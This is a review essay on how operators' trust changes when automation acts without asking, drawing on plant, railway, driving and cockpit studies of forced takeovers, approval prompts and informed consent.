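A single rating of trust can hide different reasons for trusting. Lee and Moray distinguished four, which apply to the leaking pipe as follows.

| Basis | Why the operator trusts the automation | If the computer correctly closes the valve unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The natural and social order holds, so machines and people behave in broadly regular ways | Little changes |
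| Performance | It has worked reliably and well | Trust may rise, because the action was right |
| Process | The operator understands how it works, and its methods suit the situation | Trust may fall if the operator cannot tell what triggered the action |
| Purpose | The operator knows what its designers intended it to do | Trust may fall if the operator thought it would only give advice |

An unrequested action therefore mainly threatens operators' trust in the machine's process, and can also threaten their trust in its purpose. Some evidence from the plant supports this distinction. Operators' ratings of performance followed how well the system was doing, while whether there was a fault affected their ratings of process more than their other ratings. A correct action that baffles operators can presumably reduce their trust in the same way.

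Operators' trust in the automation's purpose is easier to protect in advance. Lee and See argue that this trust often depends on whether operators have learned what the designers intended. A controller who knows from training that the computer will close valves in an emergency has less reason to feel misled when it does.

Researchers disagree about which basis of trust matters most and when. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that faith in the automation mattered early on, followed by dependability and then predictability. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee repeated their work with a rebuilt pasteurizer, starting with 12 students. She found that dependability, which Lee and See class under process, was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. In the newer experiments, trust lost after a fault could recover once the machine ran without errors,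 so the incomplete recovery in the original plant may not be typical.

### A test with alarm systems

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested the rule on 80 students and did not find support for it. The students acted as quality inspectors, judging from the lengths of bars in a picture whether a product was faulty. They worked alone first, then with a system that advised them to reject the product or let it pass. The advice was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the other half. The researchers set the difficulty so that an unaided student would be better than the worse system but not as good as the better one. Half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right.

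On a five-point scale, students' confidence in their unaided decisions averaged 3.48. Their trust after training averaged 3.35 in the better system and 2.53 in the worse one. Under the rule, students with the worse system should have ignored it, but they followed some of its advice and became less accurate than they had been alone. Students with the better system followed too little of its advice. Without feedback, they did not improve significantly on their unaided performance. With feedback, they followed more of the advice and did improve, but they would have done better still by following all of it.

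Students who trusted their system more after training relied more on its advice to let products pass, with a correlation of 0.31, or about 10% of the variance. Self-confidence did not predict how they used the advice. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that the students saw the task as teamwork, so they felt they should use some of the system's advice and also contribute something themselves.

This is a serious problem for the rule as an account of how people use advice. It matters less for the pasteurization experiments, where an operator had to choose who would run the pump, whereas the students could give the advice some weight on every picture without handing over the task. Other evidence on advice fits the rule better but is indirect. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people with favourable beliefs about a face-matching aid gained more from using it, but the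 experiment did not measure trust itself.

### Railway signallers

Students in a laboratory have little time to get to know a machine, but the 21 British railway signallers in *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) each had at least five years' experience with Automatic Route Setting. This system sets the routes for trains and decides which late train goes first, without waiting for approval or indicating which route it will set next. In their daily work, signallers manage it by exception, which means they watch it and can block it on a section of track or set a route before it does.

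The researchers observed signallers for 90 minutes at a time, recording their activity every five seconds. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time just monitoring and 9% intervening. Individuals varied widely, even on the same workstation at the same time of day, and one chose not to use the automation at all.

Signallers who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to agree that they trusted the system, could rely on it, and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Understanding was the strongest theme. Ratings of the system's competence did not differ significantly between the two groups, perhaps because a safety-critical system has to be competent before anyone installs it. When a machine already acts without prior approval, operators' understanding of how it works may therefore matter more than how well it performs.

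The comparison involved only 13 people, eight who intervened little and five who intervened a lot, and Balfe and colleagues tested many statements. It also cannot show whether understanding the system reduces intervention or whether signallers who leave it alone come to feel that they understand it. The low-intervention group was also more likely to agree that the system gave explicit information about its intended actions, which it does not do for routes, so some answers may reflect a favourable general impression. Trust did not appear to make the signallers inattentive, since ratings did not differ between those who monitored most and those who monitored least.

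### Stated trust and actual use

If trust closely governed use, trust and use should both follow a machine's reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) asked 80 people to judge whether an image contained more orange or more blue pixels, with advice from an automated assistant. Over 300 trials, the assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants saw the right answer after every trial.

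Neither trust nor self-confidence changed in step with the assistant's reliability. People who started with the reliable assistant reported more trust throughout, even when it had become no better than a coin toss. Their accuracy, however, rose and fell with the assistant's, which suggests that they kept following its advice. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, an earlier experiment, also found no significant change in either rating as reliability changed. These results may differ from those at the pasteurization plant because a pump that stops responding properly is easy to notice, whereas a slow change in the proportion of bad advice is easy to miss.

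The gap between stated trust and use also appears among professionals. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (US Army technical report 2026-01), Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 military aviators. In five-minute trials, the aviators monitored systems, communicated, tracked a target and managed resources, all at the same time. They could switch on automation for any task themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped.

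Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust technology nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. Use also didn't depend on whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable, but it varied greatly with the type of task. Aviators switched on automation themselves in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only about a third of cases for the other two tasks. They were more likely to accept prompts when their workload was high. Starting the automation themselves was more strongly linked to sustained use than accepting a prompt.

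The study had only 17 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. Its trust questionnaire also covered a whole trial, while the aviators made separate choices about four tasks. John Lee's operators distrusted particular controllers, which an overall rating would not reveal. Ranes and colleagues did not measure self-confidence, so their results do not test the rule, but they do show that a designer cannot safely infer from a questionnaire how people will use a machine under pressure.

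### When the operator has no choice

In nearly all of this research, operators decide whether to use the automation or follow its advice, and even the signallers can step in before the machine acts. A machine that takes control in an emergency removes that choice. It closes the valve whether the controller's trust in it is above or below their self-confidence, so that difference no longer determines who has control. The difference might still help predict who will object. A controller who would have chosen to work by hand has the most reason to resent a takeover, and may try to reverse it if the design allows.

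A takeover by the automation could also interrupt the cycle in which distrust leads to disuse. Operators who would never have switched it on would see how it performs, which might restore their trust if it works well or confirm their doubts if it doesn't. Ratings from people who were free to refuse the automation cannot show which is more likely, so the experiments at Tsukuba in which the computer itself took control of a plant are a more direct test.

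## What happens to trust when the machine takes control in a fast fault?

Operators seem willing to keep trusting a machine that takes control without asking if it never makes a mistake, but their trust tends to fall if it makes even occasional ones. The most direct evidence comes from work by Neville Moray, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh in the late 1990s. A recent US Army study of pilots adds evidence on what happens when automation takes tasks from busy people who are not in an emergency.

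Moray and John Lee had already studied the pasteurization plant, where operators chose when to use the automatic controllers. The later work used a simulated plant with faults that left little time to respond. The three researchers published it in *Trust, self-confidence and authority in human-machine systems* (1998) and *Adaptive automation, trust, and self-confidence in fault management of time-critical tasks* (2000).

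According to Inagaki, the plant experiments and the mathematical analysis of take-off decisions both found that automation at level 6 or above was indispensable for safety. Inagaki also argues that a designer should specify the plant, its possible faults and the tasks needed to deal with them, and then work out which arrangement is safest, because it is pointless to debate in general terms who should have the final say. By the same reasoning, this finding applies to the faults the group studied, and a plant whose faults develop over an hour may do well with ask first.

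A machine can save the plant and still lose the operator's trust, though, so the effect on trust needs separate evidence.

### Following trust from trial to trial

Most studies measure trust once, with a questionnaire at the end, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* points out. A single rating can show that people trust a reliable machine more than an unreliable one, but it cannot show which events changed their minds. Itoh and colleagues went further in their 1999 paper. They analysed participants' ratings of trust in the efficacy of automation that could change its own level, in four ways:

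| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparison of reliability levels | Trust was high when reliability was high, and low when it was low |
| Model of how trust changes over time | Trust fell when the automation made an error, and also when the participant disagreed with automation that was right |
| Changes in trust at each reliability level | Trust tended to stay the same with completely reliable automation, and to change with reliable but imperfect automation |
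| Safety actions that the participant could not stop | Trust did not decline at 100% reliability, but tended to decline when reliability was high but short of 100% |

The first result is unsurprising. The other three matter more for a machine that acts first, because they suggest that a small shortfall from perfect performance affects trust more than its size would imply, and that being right is not always enough to earn the operator's trust.

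### How the lag model works

The model in the second analysis is a *first-order lag*, in which trust after each trial depends partly on trust after the previous trial and partly on what has just happened. A thermometer moved from a warm room to a cold one behaves similarly, closing a fixed share of the remaining temperature difference each minute. Lee and Moray's equation for the pasteurization plant also spread the effect of a fault over several trials.

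One simple way to write such a model, with separate terms for errors and disagreements, is:

*Tₜ = a·Tₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)·M − e·Eₜ − d·Dₜ*

*T* is trust, *a* is the share of the old rating that carries over, and *M* is the level at which trust settles if nothing goes wrong. *E* is 1 if the machine makes an error on that trial and 0 otherwise. *D* is 1 if the machine is right but the operator thinks it is wrong. The sizes of the two losses are *e* and *d*.

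This form and the numbers below are illustrative, not Itoh and colleagues' estimates. Suppose trust starts at 9 out of 10, *a* is 0.8, *M* is 9, an error subtracts 2 points and a disagreement subtracts 1.

| Trial | What happens | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine is right, but the operator disagrees | 8.0 |
| 2 | The machine is right and the operator agrees | 8.2 |
| 3 | The machine is right and the operator agrees | 8.4 |
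| 4 | The machine makes an error | 6.5 |
| 5 | The machine is right and the operator agrees | 7.0 |
| 6 | The machine is right and the operator agrees | 7.4 |

Trust is still well below its earlier level two good trials after the error. Because it recovers slowly, frequent small losses add up. With these numbers, the long-run average trust rating is 8 both for a machine that makes an error on one trial in ten and for a machine that never makes an error but whose operator disagrees with it on one trial in five. The second machine's logs would show no errors, so an engineer reading them might not understand why the operators don't like it.

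The lag model describes only trust. Under the rule from the pasteurization experiments, the operator's next action also depends on self-confidence, which might fall too if the operator learns that the objection was mistaken. The operator might then leave more of the work to the machine despite trusting it less.

### Disagreeing with a machine that is right

Suppose the computer closes the valve on the leaking pipe because a small pressure drop and a rise in temperature further along together indicate a leak. The controller has seen only the pressure gauge, which is still within its normal range, and concludes that the computer has shut down a healthy line. Unless somebody explains the diagnosis afterwards, the controller will probably remember the correct shutdown as an error.

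Fast faults are likely to produce more of these disagreements, since the operator has less time to gather the evidence that the computer used. Itoh and colleagues conclude that the operator's situation awareness is important in making this kind of automation acceptable. That seems a reasonable inference from the disagreement result, but the ratings were about whether the automation worked, and a person can believe that a machine works and still object to its authority.

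Trust in the perfect machine tended to stay the same. This is puzzling, because if trust falls whenever a participant disagrees with a machine that is right, it should sometimes fall with a perfect machine too. Participants may have soon learned that the machine was always right and stopped disagreeing with it, or they may still have disagreed occasionally but then decided that the machine was right.

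A little arithmetic makes the second explanation plausible. Assume that there are two possible actions, only one of which is right, that the operator picks it 90% of the time, and that the operator and the machine make mistakes independently. If *r* is the machine's reliability and *s* the operator's, then when they disagree the chance that the machine is right is:

*r*(1 − *s*) / [*r*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *r*)]

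| Machine's reliability | Chance that the machine is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 95% | 68% |
| 90% | 50% |

With a perfect machine, an operator who knows its record can put every disagreement down to their own mistake. If the machine is 95% reliable, the operator will be right in about a third of disagreements. An operator could then rationally stop giving the machine the benefit of the doubt, which might be why trust was stable with perfect automation and varied when the automation was slightly less reliable.

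In a real cockpit, a disagreement between pilot and autopilot can turn into a struggle over the controls. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya, in which the pilot unintentionally switched the autopilot to go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. The pilot then decided to land but did not follow the correct procedure for cancelling the mode. The harder the pilot pushed to descend, the more strongly the autopilot corrected to climb. The autopilot was working properly in that it was carrying out the last command it had received. In a case like this, the operator's rating of the autopilot's reliability hardly matters, because the two keep working against each other.

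### Actions that the operator cannot stop

The fourth analysis comes closest to the case of a machine taking control in an emergency. The automation carried out safety actions and the human could not intervene, so the automation had more authority than a veto window allows, and at least as much as announce and act.

*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* quotes Mayer and colleagues, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This definition fits a fast fault particularly well because the operator has no chance to veto the machine's action. An operator with a veto needs much less trust. A plant controller may say that the computer is reliable while keeping a finger near the stop button, and nobody can tell how much of the controller's calm comes from the computer and how much from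 the button. Without the button, the controller has only the computer to rely on.

It is therefore encouraging that trust did not decline at 100% reliability. Loss of control alone apparently did not make people trust the automation less. If participants had resented the loss of control itself, their ratings should have dropped even when the machine made no errors. They may still have resented it without showing it on a scale about efficacy.

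The decline at high but imperfect reliability has several possible explanations. Participants may have seen some errors and adjusted. They may also have started with unrealistic expectations. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often expect automation to be flawless, and then underestimate its reliability when it turns out not to be. Or the lack of a veto may have made each error worse, because participants could see it coming but could not stop it. If helplessness does make the decline worse, a veto might be worth having even if operators almost never use it in time, but it will not restore trust if errors alone are the cause. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the same machine, making the same errors, with and without a veto.

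Inagaki still treated the matter as open in his 2003 chapter on adaptive automation. His list of questions that designers have to ask includes how people feel and respond when automation overrides them for safety reasons.

### When lower trust is safer

A fall in trust may be appropriate. If participants begin by assuming that a machine is perfect and it is right 95% of the time, their trust ought to fall. The goal is for them to rely on it about as much as its accuracy justifies, and relying on it too much can be dangerous in the emergencies it was built to handle.

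Inagaki and Yokoba (2000) tested car drivers with an imaginary warning system that told them to brake when the car ahead slowed sharply. One version's failures were more often false alarms, and the other's were more often missed dangers. In both versions, 90% of the warnings that drivers heard were true. Inagaki reports that the drivers fell into two groups. One group braked faster overall, and especially fast with the version that tended to miss dangers, whose warnings drivers had good reason to believe. The other group was slower and reacted at the same speed with both versions.

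The researchers also asked the drivers whether they had relied on the system. Those who said they had were the slower group, and the faster group had watched the road themselves. Inagaki's explanation is that drivers who relied on the warning checked the traffic only once they heard it, while the others already knew what was happening. The faster drivers also made good use of the warnings, which suggests that they trusted the system even though they kept watching the road.

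Low trust also slows people down. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka found in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake. A warning system therefore works best when drivers trust its warnings but don't wait for them before acting. This is hard to sustain over years of uneventful driving, and Inagaki doubts that the balance is easy to achieve in practice.

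Automatic braking avoids this delay, but an operator who has stopped watching cannot easily notice when the machine acts wrongly or resume control when the machine hands it back. High trust after the machine takes control could mean that the operator understood and endorsed what it did, or was not paying much attention.

### Pilots who could not refuse the automation

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested takeovers on 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four computer tasks at once. They pressed buttons to turn off lights, retuned radios when they heard their call sign, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level.

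An automated system could take over any of these tasks. The researchers had estimated the mental workload of 192 task combinations in advance, so the software could track the aviator's expected workload from moment to moment without measuring it. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the system chose the task whose automation would reduce workload most. When it fell below a lower threshold, the system chose a task to return to the aviator.

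Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions, which combined two differences:

- With a *voluntary* handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task or taking it back, and the aviator decided. With a *forced* handoff, the system made the change itself, and the aviator could neither refuse it nor reverse it.
- With a *transparent* display, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let the aviator adjust to some extent how the system made its decisions. With an *opaque* display, the aviator saw only the switches.

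The voluntary condition resembles ask first. The forced condition is at level 7 or higher, although the system was relieving a busy person rather than dealing with a fault that threatened the aircraft. The researchers set the system to perform at about 80% on each task, or 85% for tracking, similar to a novice or slightly better.

At intervals the screen went blank and the aviators answered questions that tested their situation awareness. *Perception* questions asked about the display's current state, *comprehension* questions about what had been happening, and *projection* questions about what would happen next. The table shows the average results, with performance scores reversed so that higher is better.

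| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Light-monitoring score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
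| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Trust in the system's performance (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Looking time on the fuel task while automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs improved situation awareness and increased trust, that transparent displays increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and that an opaque display with voluntary handoffs was the best combination. The results support some of these conclusions much better than others.

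The handoff method had no significant overall effect on workload. The aviators' workload ratings barely differed between the four conditions, and physiological measures such as heart-rate variability and pupil size did not differ significantly either after correction for the number of tests. Radio performance was much better with voluntary handoffs, but the score may partly reflect whether the aviator or the machine was working the radio, because the score for an automated task depended on the machine.

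The finding on transparency is harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues write that transparent displays made multitasking less efficient and monitoring worse, but their averages show higher scores on both in the transparent conditions. They also write that projection was better with opaque displays, but the averages are 0.21 and 0.36 for opaque displays and 0.72 and 0.54 for transparent ones. Either the averages or the interpretation must be reversed. Until someone resolves this, a designer should not use the study as a reason to hide the automation's workings from pilots.

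For situation awareness, the averages agree with the conclusion about handoffs. Comprehension averaged about 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones, one of the largest differences in the study. Part of this difference may come from a comprehension question that asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round, which is easier to remember for people who flipped the switches themselves. Still, not knowing which tasks the machine is doing is a problem for a pilot, whatever the reason.

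Aviators noticed slightly more under forced handoffs, averaging 0.64 on perception against 0.56, but they understood less of how the situation had come about. They may have noticed more because they had no suggestions to consider and so had more attention left for the display, or because they watched it more closely when it could change without their consent.

Trust was higher with voluntary handoffs than with forced ones when the researchers combined all their measures, but this was mostly due to where the aviators looked. Their stated trust in the system's performance was only about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, which was not significant. The only individual measure that differed significantly after correction, and then barely, was looking time on the automated fuel task, which was about twice as high with forced handoffs.

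Vogl and colleagues treat this extra looking as a sign of distrust, and it may be. Checking on a machine also takes attention away from other tasks. Inagaki describes a similar problem between two people in the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, where the co-pilot seems to have become so preoccupied with the captain's flying that he did not make the required calls of altitude, speed and rate of descent. But the aviators in the forced condition also had a practical reason to watch the fuel, because the system could give the task back at any moment without asking. Some checking is also sensible when a machine performs at 80%. In Inagaki and Yokoba's experiment, the drivers who kept watching the road braked in time, though they would have scored badly on this measure of trust.

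The study is decent evidence that people understand less of what is going on when a machine takes and returns tasks without asking, but weak evidence that they trust the machine less. Its recommendations are fairly close to Inagaki's position. Vogl and colleagues want voluntary handoffs as the default, but would keep forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision or loss of control, provided that the system gives a clear justification and lets the pilot resume control quickly.

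### From the laboratory to a real emergency

Using real aviators instead of students makes the Army study more persuasive, but less so than it seems, because the software is deliberately simple. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, list as an advantage that non-pilots can easily understand and do the tasks. The aviators, though expert at flying, were therefore beginners at the tasks in the experiment. An experienced pilot in a familiar aircraft has much more confidence to lose and much better grounds for disagreeing with the machine.

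The frequency of faults is a bigger difference. Laboratory participants meet one fault or handoff after another, because an experiment that waited years for a fault would be hard to fund. In the illustration of the lag model, about half of the trust lost through an error returns after three good trials, which might take a few minutes in a laboratory. If a trial means a real emergency in a power station, three of them could take longer than a career, and a controller who saw the computer wrongly shut down the plant in their second year may retire before regaining half of the trust they lost.

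Because emergencies are rare, the most encouraging result, that trust held when the machine was perfect, may also apply to imperfect machines. Inagaki calls it unrealistic to assume that a computer never fails, but operators respond to the errors they see or hear about, not to a failure rate in a safety file. If a system acts wrongly once in a thousand activations and an operator experiences three activations in a working life, there is a 99.7% chance that the operator will see no errors. Most operators would then be in the same position as the participants with perfect automation, at least until an accident elsewhere made the news.

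This works only if needless activations are rare too. If most of a detector's alarms are false and the machine acts on all of them, operators will mostly see it act by mistake. False alarms led some crews to ignore the early ground-proximity systems, which only sounded warnings. Operators would presumably have lost trust sooner in a system that closed valves or seized the controls on the same evidence.

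Mistakes in a real emergency also have consequences that a simulation can't reproduce. Balfe and colleagues note that operators are more likely to stop using automation if a wrong decision creates further problems for someone already overloaded. But they also cite pasteurization experiments in which people used quite unreliable automation during faults because they could not cope by hand. A frightened operator might be grateful for any help, or might be startled by a valve that closes by itself and spend the next critical seconds trying to find out why it closed.

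Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which trained crews face unexpected and dangerous faults with different kinds of automation, but a good simulator could get closer than the existing studies. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* proposes studies that vary urgency, the automation's reliability and who has authority, and then measure workload, startle, takeover performance and trust after the event. It also predicts that gradual and reversible transfers of control will generally work better than abrupt ones, except when harm is so close that something must act at once.

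## Do operators prefer to be asked, and does asking keep them in control?

Most airline pilots say they want automation to ask before it acts, mainly so they can stay in control. In a flight simulator, though, pilots who were asked first often approved actions they should have refused. Asking first keeps operators in control only if they can tell what the proposed action will do in time to refuse it.

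There are good reasons to expect asking to help. The US Army aviators understood more of what was going on if they decided for themselves when to hand over a task than if the system took tasks without asking. But those tasks were simple, such as retuning a radio, and a pilot who approves a new flight path has a much more complicated decision to make.

### What airline pilots said they wanted

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about three ways of managing cockpit automation: management by consent (asking first), management by exception, and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control.

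Operators' preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical. The effect of time and workload fits Rouse's argument that people have little attention to spare for a machine when they most need its help. The effect of criticality makes sense too, since few people want to approve every routine adjustment.

Pilots are more willing to let the machine act when a situation is urgent, but they want to be asked when it is critical. Emergencies are usually both, so the survey gives little guidance on what pilots would want when the aircraft is twenty seconds from hitting the ground, which is the kind of case Inagaki uses to argue for machine authority.

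Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point. Asking for approval first might prevent some surprises, but a pilot can approve an instruction, or even type it in, and still not expect what the aircraft does next. The figure alone does not show how many of the surprises began that way.

Many pilots also said that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult, or both. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reports that more than 75% of the override problems pilots described involved reprogramming the automation rather than taking manual control. This also affects consent. Refusing a proposed descent can be much more work than accepting it, because the pilot still has to fly another descent and may have to program it.

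### Formal and informed consent

Suppose the computer at the chemical plant displays "Close valve 12?" and the controller presses "Yes". The valve also supplies cooling water to another part of the plant, but the message does not mention this and the controller has forgotten it. The controller has given *formal consent*, because the computer asked and the controller agreed. *Informed consent* would also require the controller to understand that the cooling will stop and to have time to object, but the plant's log would not show whether these conditions were met.

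In a cockpit, many actions that need consent begin with a clearance, air traffic control's permission to fly a particular route, altitude or speed. With data link, the clearance arrives as a digital message instead of by voice, and the automation may load it straight into the flight computer. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two types of problem that a pilot should notice before agreeing.

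In a *goal conflict*, the clearance itself is wrong for the flight. It may contradict a regulation or another constraint, or be impossible to follow, such as a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft.

In an *implementation conflict*, the clearance may be fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries out the task in an undesirable way. For example, when a pilot changes the landing runway in a Boeing 757's flight computer, the computer also deletes the altitude limits for the descent, often without the pilot noticing. According to Olson, the designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction, so the pilot would want to plan a new descent. But if the aircraft is only switching to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects it to respect the old limits.

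The design of the approval step affects how much thought operators give it. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) had people supervise four simulated drones and classify the soldiers the drones photographed as friendly, enemy or neutral. The participant made the final decision in both conditions. In the "advice" condition, the drone suggested a classification, and the participant had to select one from a menu and confirm it. In the "consent" condition, the drone's choice was already selected, so the participant only had to click to confirm.

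### Thirty pilots and eight descents

Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, tested pilots by issuing unacceptable clearances and measuring whether they noticed. This tests consent better than asking pilots how in control they feel, because a pilot who feels fully in control may still accept a bad clearance.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, ran a similar test with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, and each descent contained a different conflict. Some conflicts came from incompatible goals within the clearance, and others from how the automation carried it out. The researchers also examined the effects of time pressure and display design.

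The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, so they did not refuse the proposed actions or intervene. Time pressure made this worse. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and they were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

These were qualified pilots working with proposals for an aircraft they knew, so inexperience with computers or flying does not explain the result. Experience with the aircraft mattered, but more hours did not always help. Olson reports that pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current type were the least likely to notice when an automated data-link system behaved inappropriately, and suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet seen enough on the job to make up for it.

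Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. A pilot who trusts the controller would presumably check a clearance less carefully. The effect of low trust in automation is more surprising, since distrustful pilots might be expected to check more. Perhaps they use the automation less and so have a poorer idea of what it will do. Whatever the reason, designers cannot rely on distrust to make operators good at spotting errors.

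The simulator work also showed that pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state when the automation loaded clearances by itself. They were less likely to notice when a clearance to "descend" gave an altitude above them. When pilots accepted such a clearance and the aircraft climbed, some responded late or looked for a fault in the autopilot, which was correctly flying to the altitude in the clearance. This experience may lead a pilot to trust a working autopilot less.

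### Why pilots approve what they should refuse

Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do, two problems that make each other worse. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all the instruments regularly but mostly check the ones that will confirm what they expect. A pilot who expects a descent, for example, looks for signs of a descent and finds them. This is efficient when the expectation is right.

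It also explains why extra actions are so hard to catch. A pilot who expects a descent notices if the automation fails to start it. But if the automation starts the descent and also deletes an altitude limit, everything the pilot planned to check looks correct, and no pilot can check for every possible unwanted action before pressing "accept".

Good feedback could make up for wrong expectations by drawing attention to the deletion. But a flight computer holds far more information than it can show at once, so pilots have to know which page they need and remember where to find it. In Olson's simulator work, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page with the information they needed still missed the error. Olson blames the layout, which was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

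Time pressure makes it harder to check information and to reason about it. Olson cites a review of decision-making research in which people under time pressure used less information, gave more weight to sources they considered important, and tended to stick to one strategy. A hurried pilot may therefore check the altitude in a clearance but not how the clearance affects the rest of the descent. This can make the operator's consent a weaker safeguard against a machine's mistakes in an emergency.

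Some proposals are too complicated to check even with more time. Layton, Smith and McCoy studied pilots using a computer that suggested flight plans. According to Olson, the pilots often followed risky suggestions when the computer had not accounted for where hazardous weather was heading. Olson counts this as a limit on the pilots' authority, because people who cannot assess a proposal have little control over whether a bad one goes ahead. Johnson and colleagues raised a similar problem about computers that filter options.

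Asking a second person does not help much if both people have the same incomplete information. Olson cites research by Mosier and Skitka in which the second crew member caught relatively few errors. A dispatcher or an air traffic controller may help more because they have different information.

Asking for consent still has advantages. Rebensky and colleagues cite earlier drone research in which performance improved more when the machine asked for consent than under manual control or full autonomy. They suggest that manual control did not reduce the operator's workload, while full autonomy involved the operator too little in the decision. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews other laboratory studies, in which participants' main task was to check a machine's plans against set criteria. Olson and Sarter's pilots, by contrast, had to check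 clearances while managing a descent. People may be much better at giving informed consent when they have little else to do.

Approval prompts in AI agents may have similar weaknesses. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points out that fatigue, misplaced trust and time pressure can undermine human approval.

### How poor checking changes the calculation

The earlier comparison of asking first with acting first assumed that the operator always refuses a false alarm, but the simulator results show that operators do not always do so. Let *d* be the chance that the operator recognises a false alarm and refuses the action. As before, *p* is for true alarms, *q* is for late approval, *L* is the loss from a late response and *C* is the loss from a needless action. The operator still approves every true alarm eventually.

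The expected loss from asking first is now:

*p·q·L* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *d*)·*C*

The expected loss from acting first is still (1 − *p*)·*C*, so acting first is better when:

*p·q·L* > (1 − *p*)·*d·C*

For the leak detector with only 9% true alarms, suppose again that approval is late 30% of the time, a late response causes a loss of 100, and a needless action causes a loss of 5. If the operator recognises every false alarm, the expected loss is 2.7 from asking first and about 4.6 from acting first. If the operator recognises only half of the false alarms, the expected loss from asking first rises to about 5.0, and acting first becomes slightly better. The two options are equal when the operator recognises about 59% of false alarms.

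The result is very different if needless actions are very harmful and approval is rarely late. In the earlier example, 10% of alarms are true, 5% of approvals are late, a late response causes a loss of 100 and a needless action causes a loss of 20. Asking first is then better if the operator catches at least about 3% of the false alarms. Even a poor check can be worthwhile when it takes little time and the machine's mistakes do a lot of harm.

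The numbers are invented, and *d* and *q* are not independent in practice. More time to think should help operators recognise more false alarms, but it also makes more of their approvals late. Better displays might improve checking without taking more time.

### Showing what a proposal would do

Olson and Sarter compared text with graphics for data-link messages. A text message might give a new altitude and the point by which the aircraft must reach it. The pilot has to combine these with the current altitude, speed and existing limits to see whether the clearance makes sense. A side-view picture of the descent could show an impossible climb or a missing limit directly.

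Olson recommends graphics, including displays of the vertical flight path, for information that pilots would otherwise have to combine in their heads. This is a reasonable design principle, but it rests on general research about displays rather than on a measured improvement in the simulator, so designers cannot use it to estimate how many more conflicts pilots would catch.

Two of Olson's other recommendations address the unexpected extra actions more directly. The first is to highlight important changes with colour, brightness or sound, so that pilots don't have to find them on another page. The second is for the automation to show what it is about to do and why. For the runway change, it might display "Altitude limits will be deleted because the runway has changed" before the pilot accepts. A pilot moving to a parallel runway could then see that this reason did not apply.

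A computer could also look for conflicts itself. Olson describes an experimental "agenda manager" that inferred pilots' goals from what they said and did, and compared them with the automation's goals. By 2001 it had been only partly successful. Such a system would reduce the operator's burden, but the operator would have to trust it to find the conflicts that matter.

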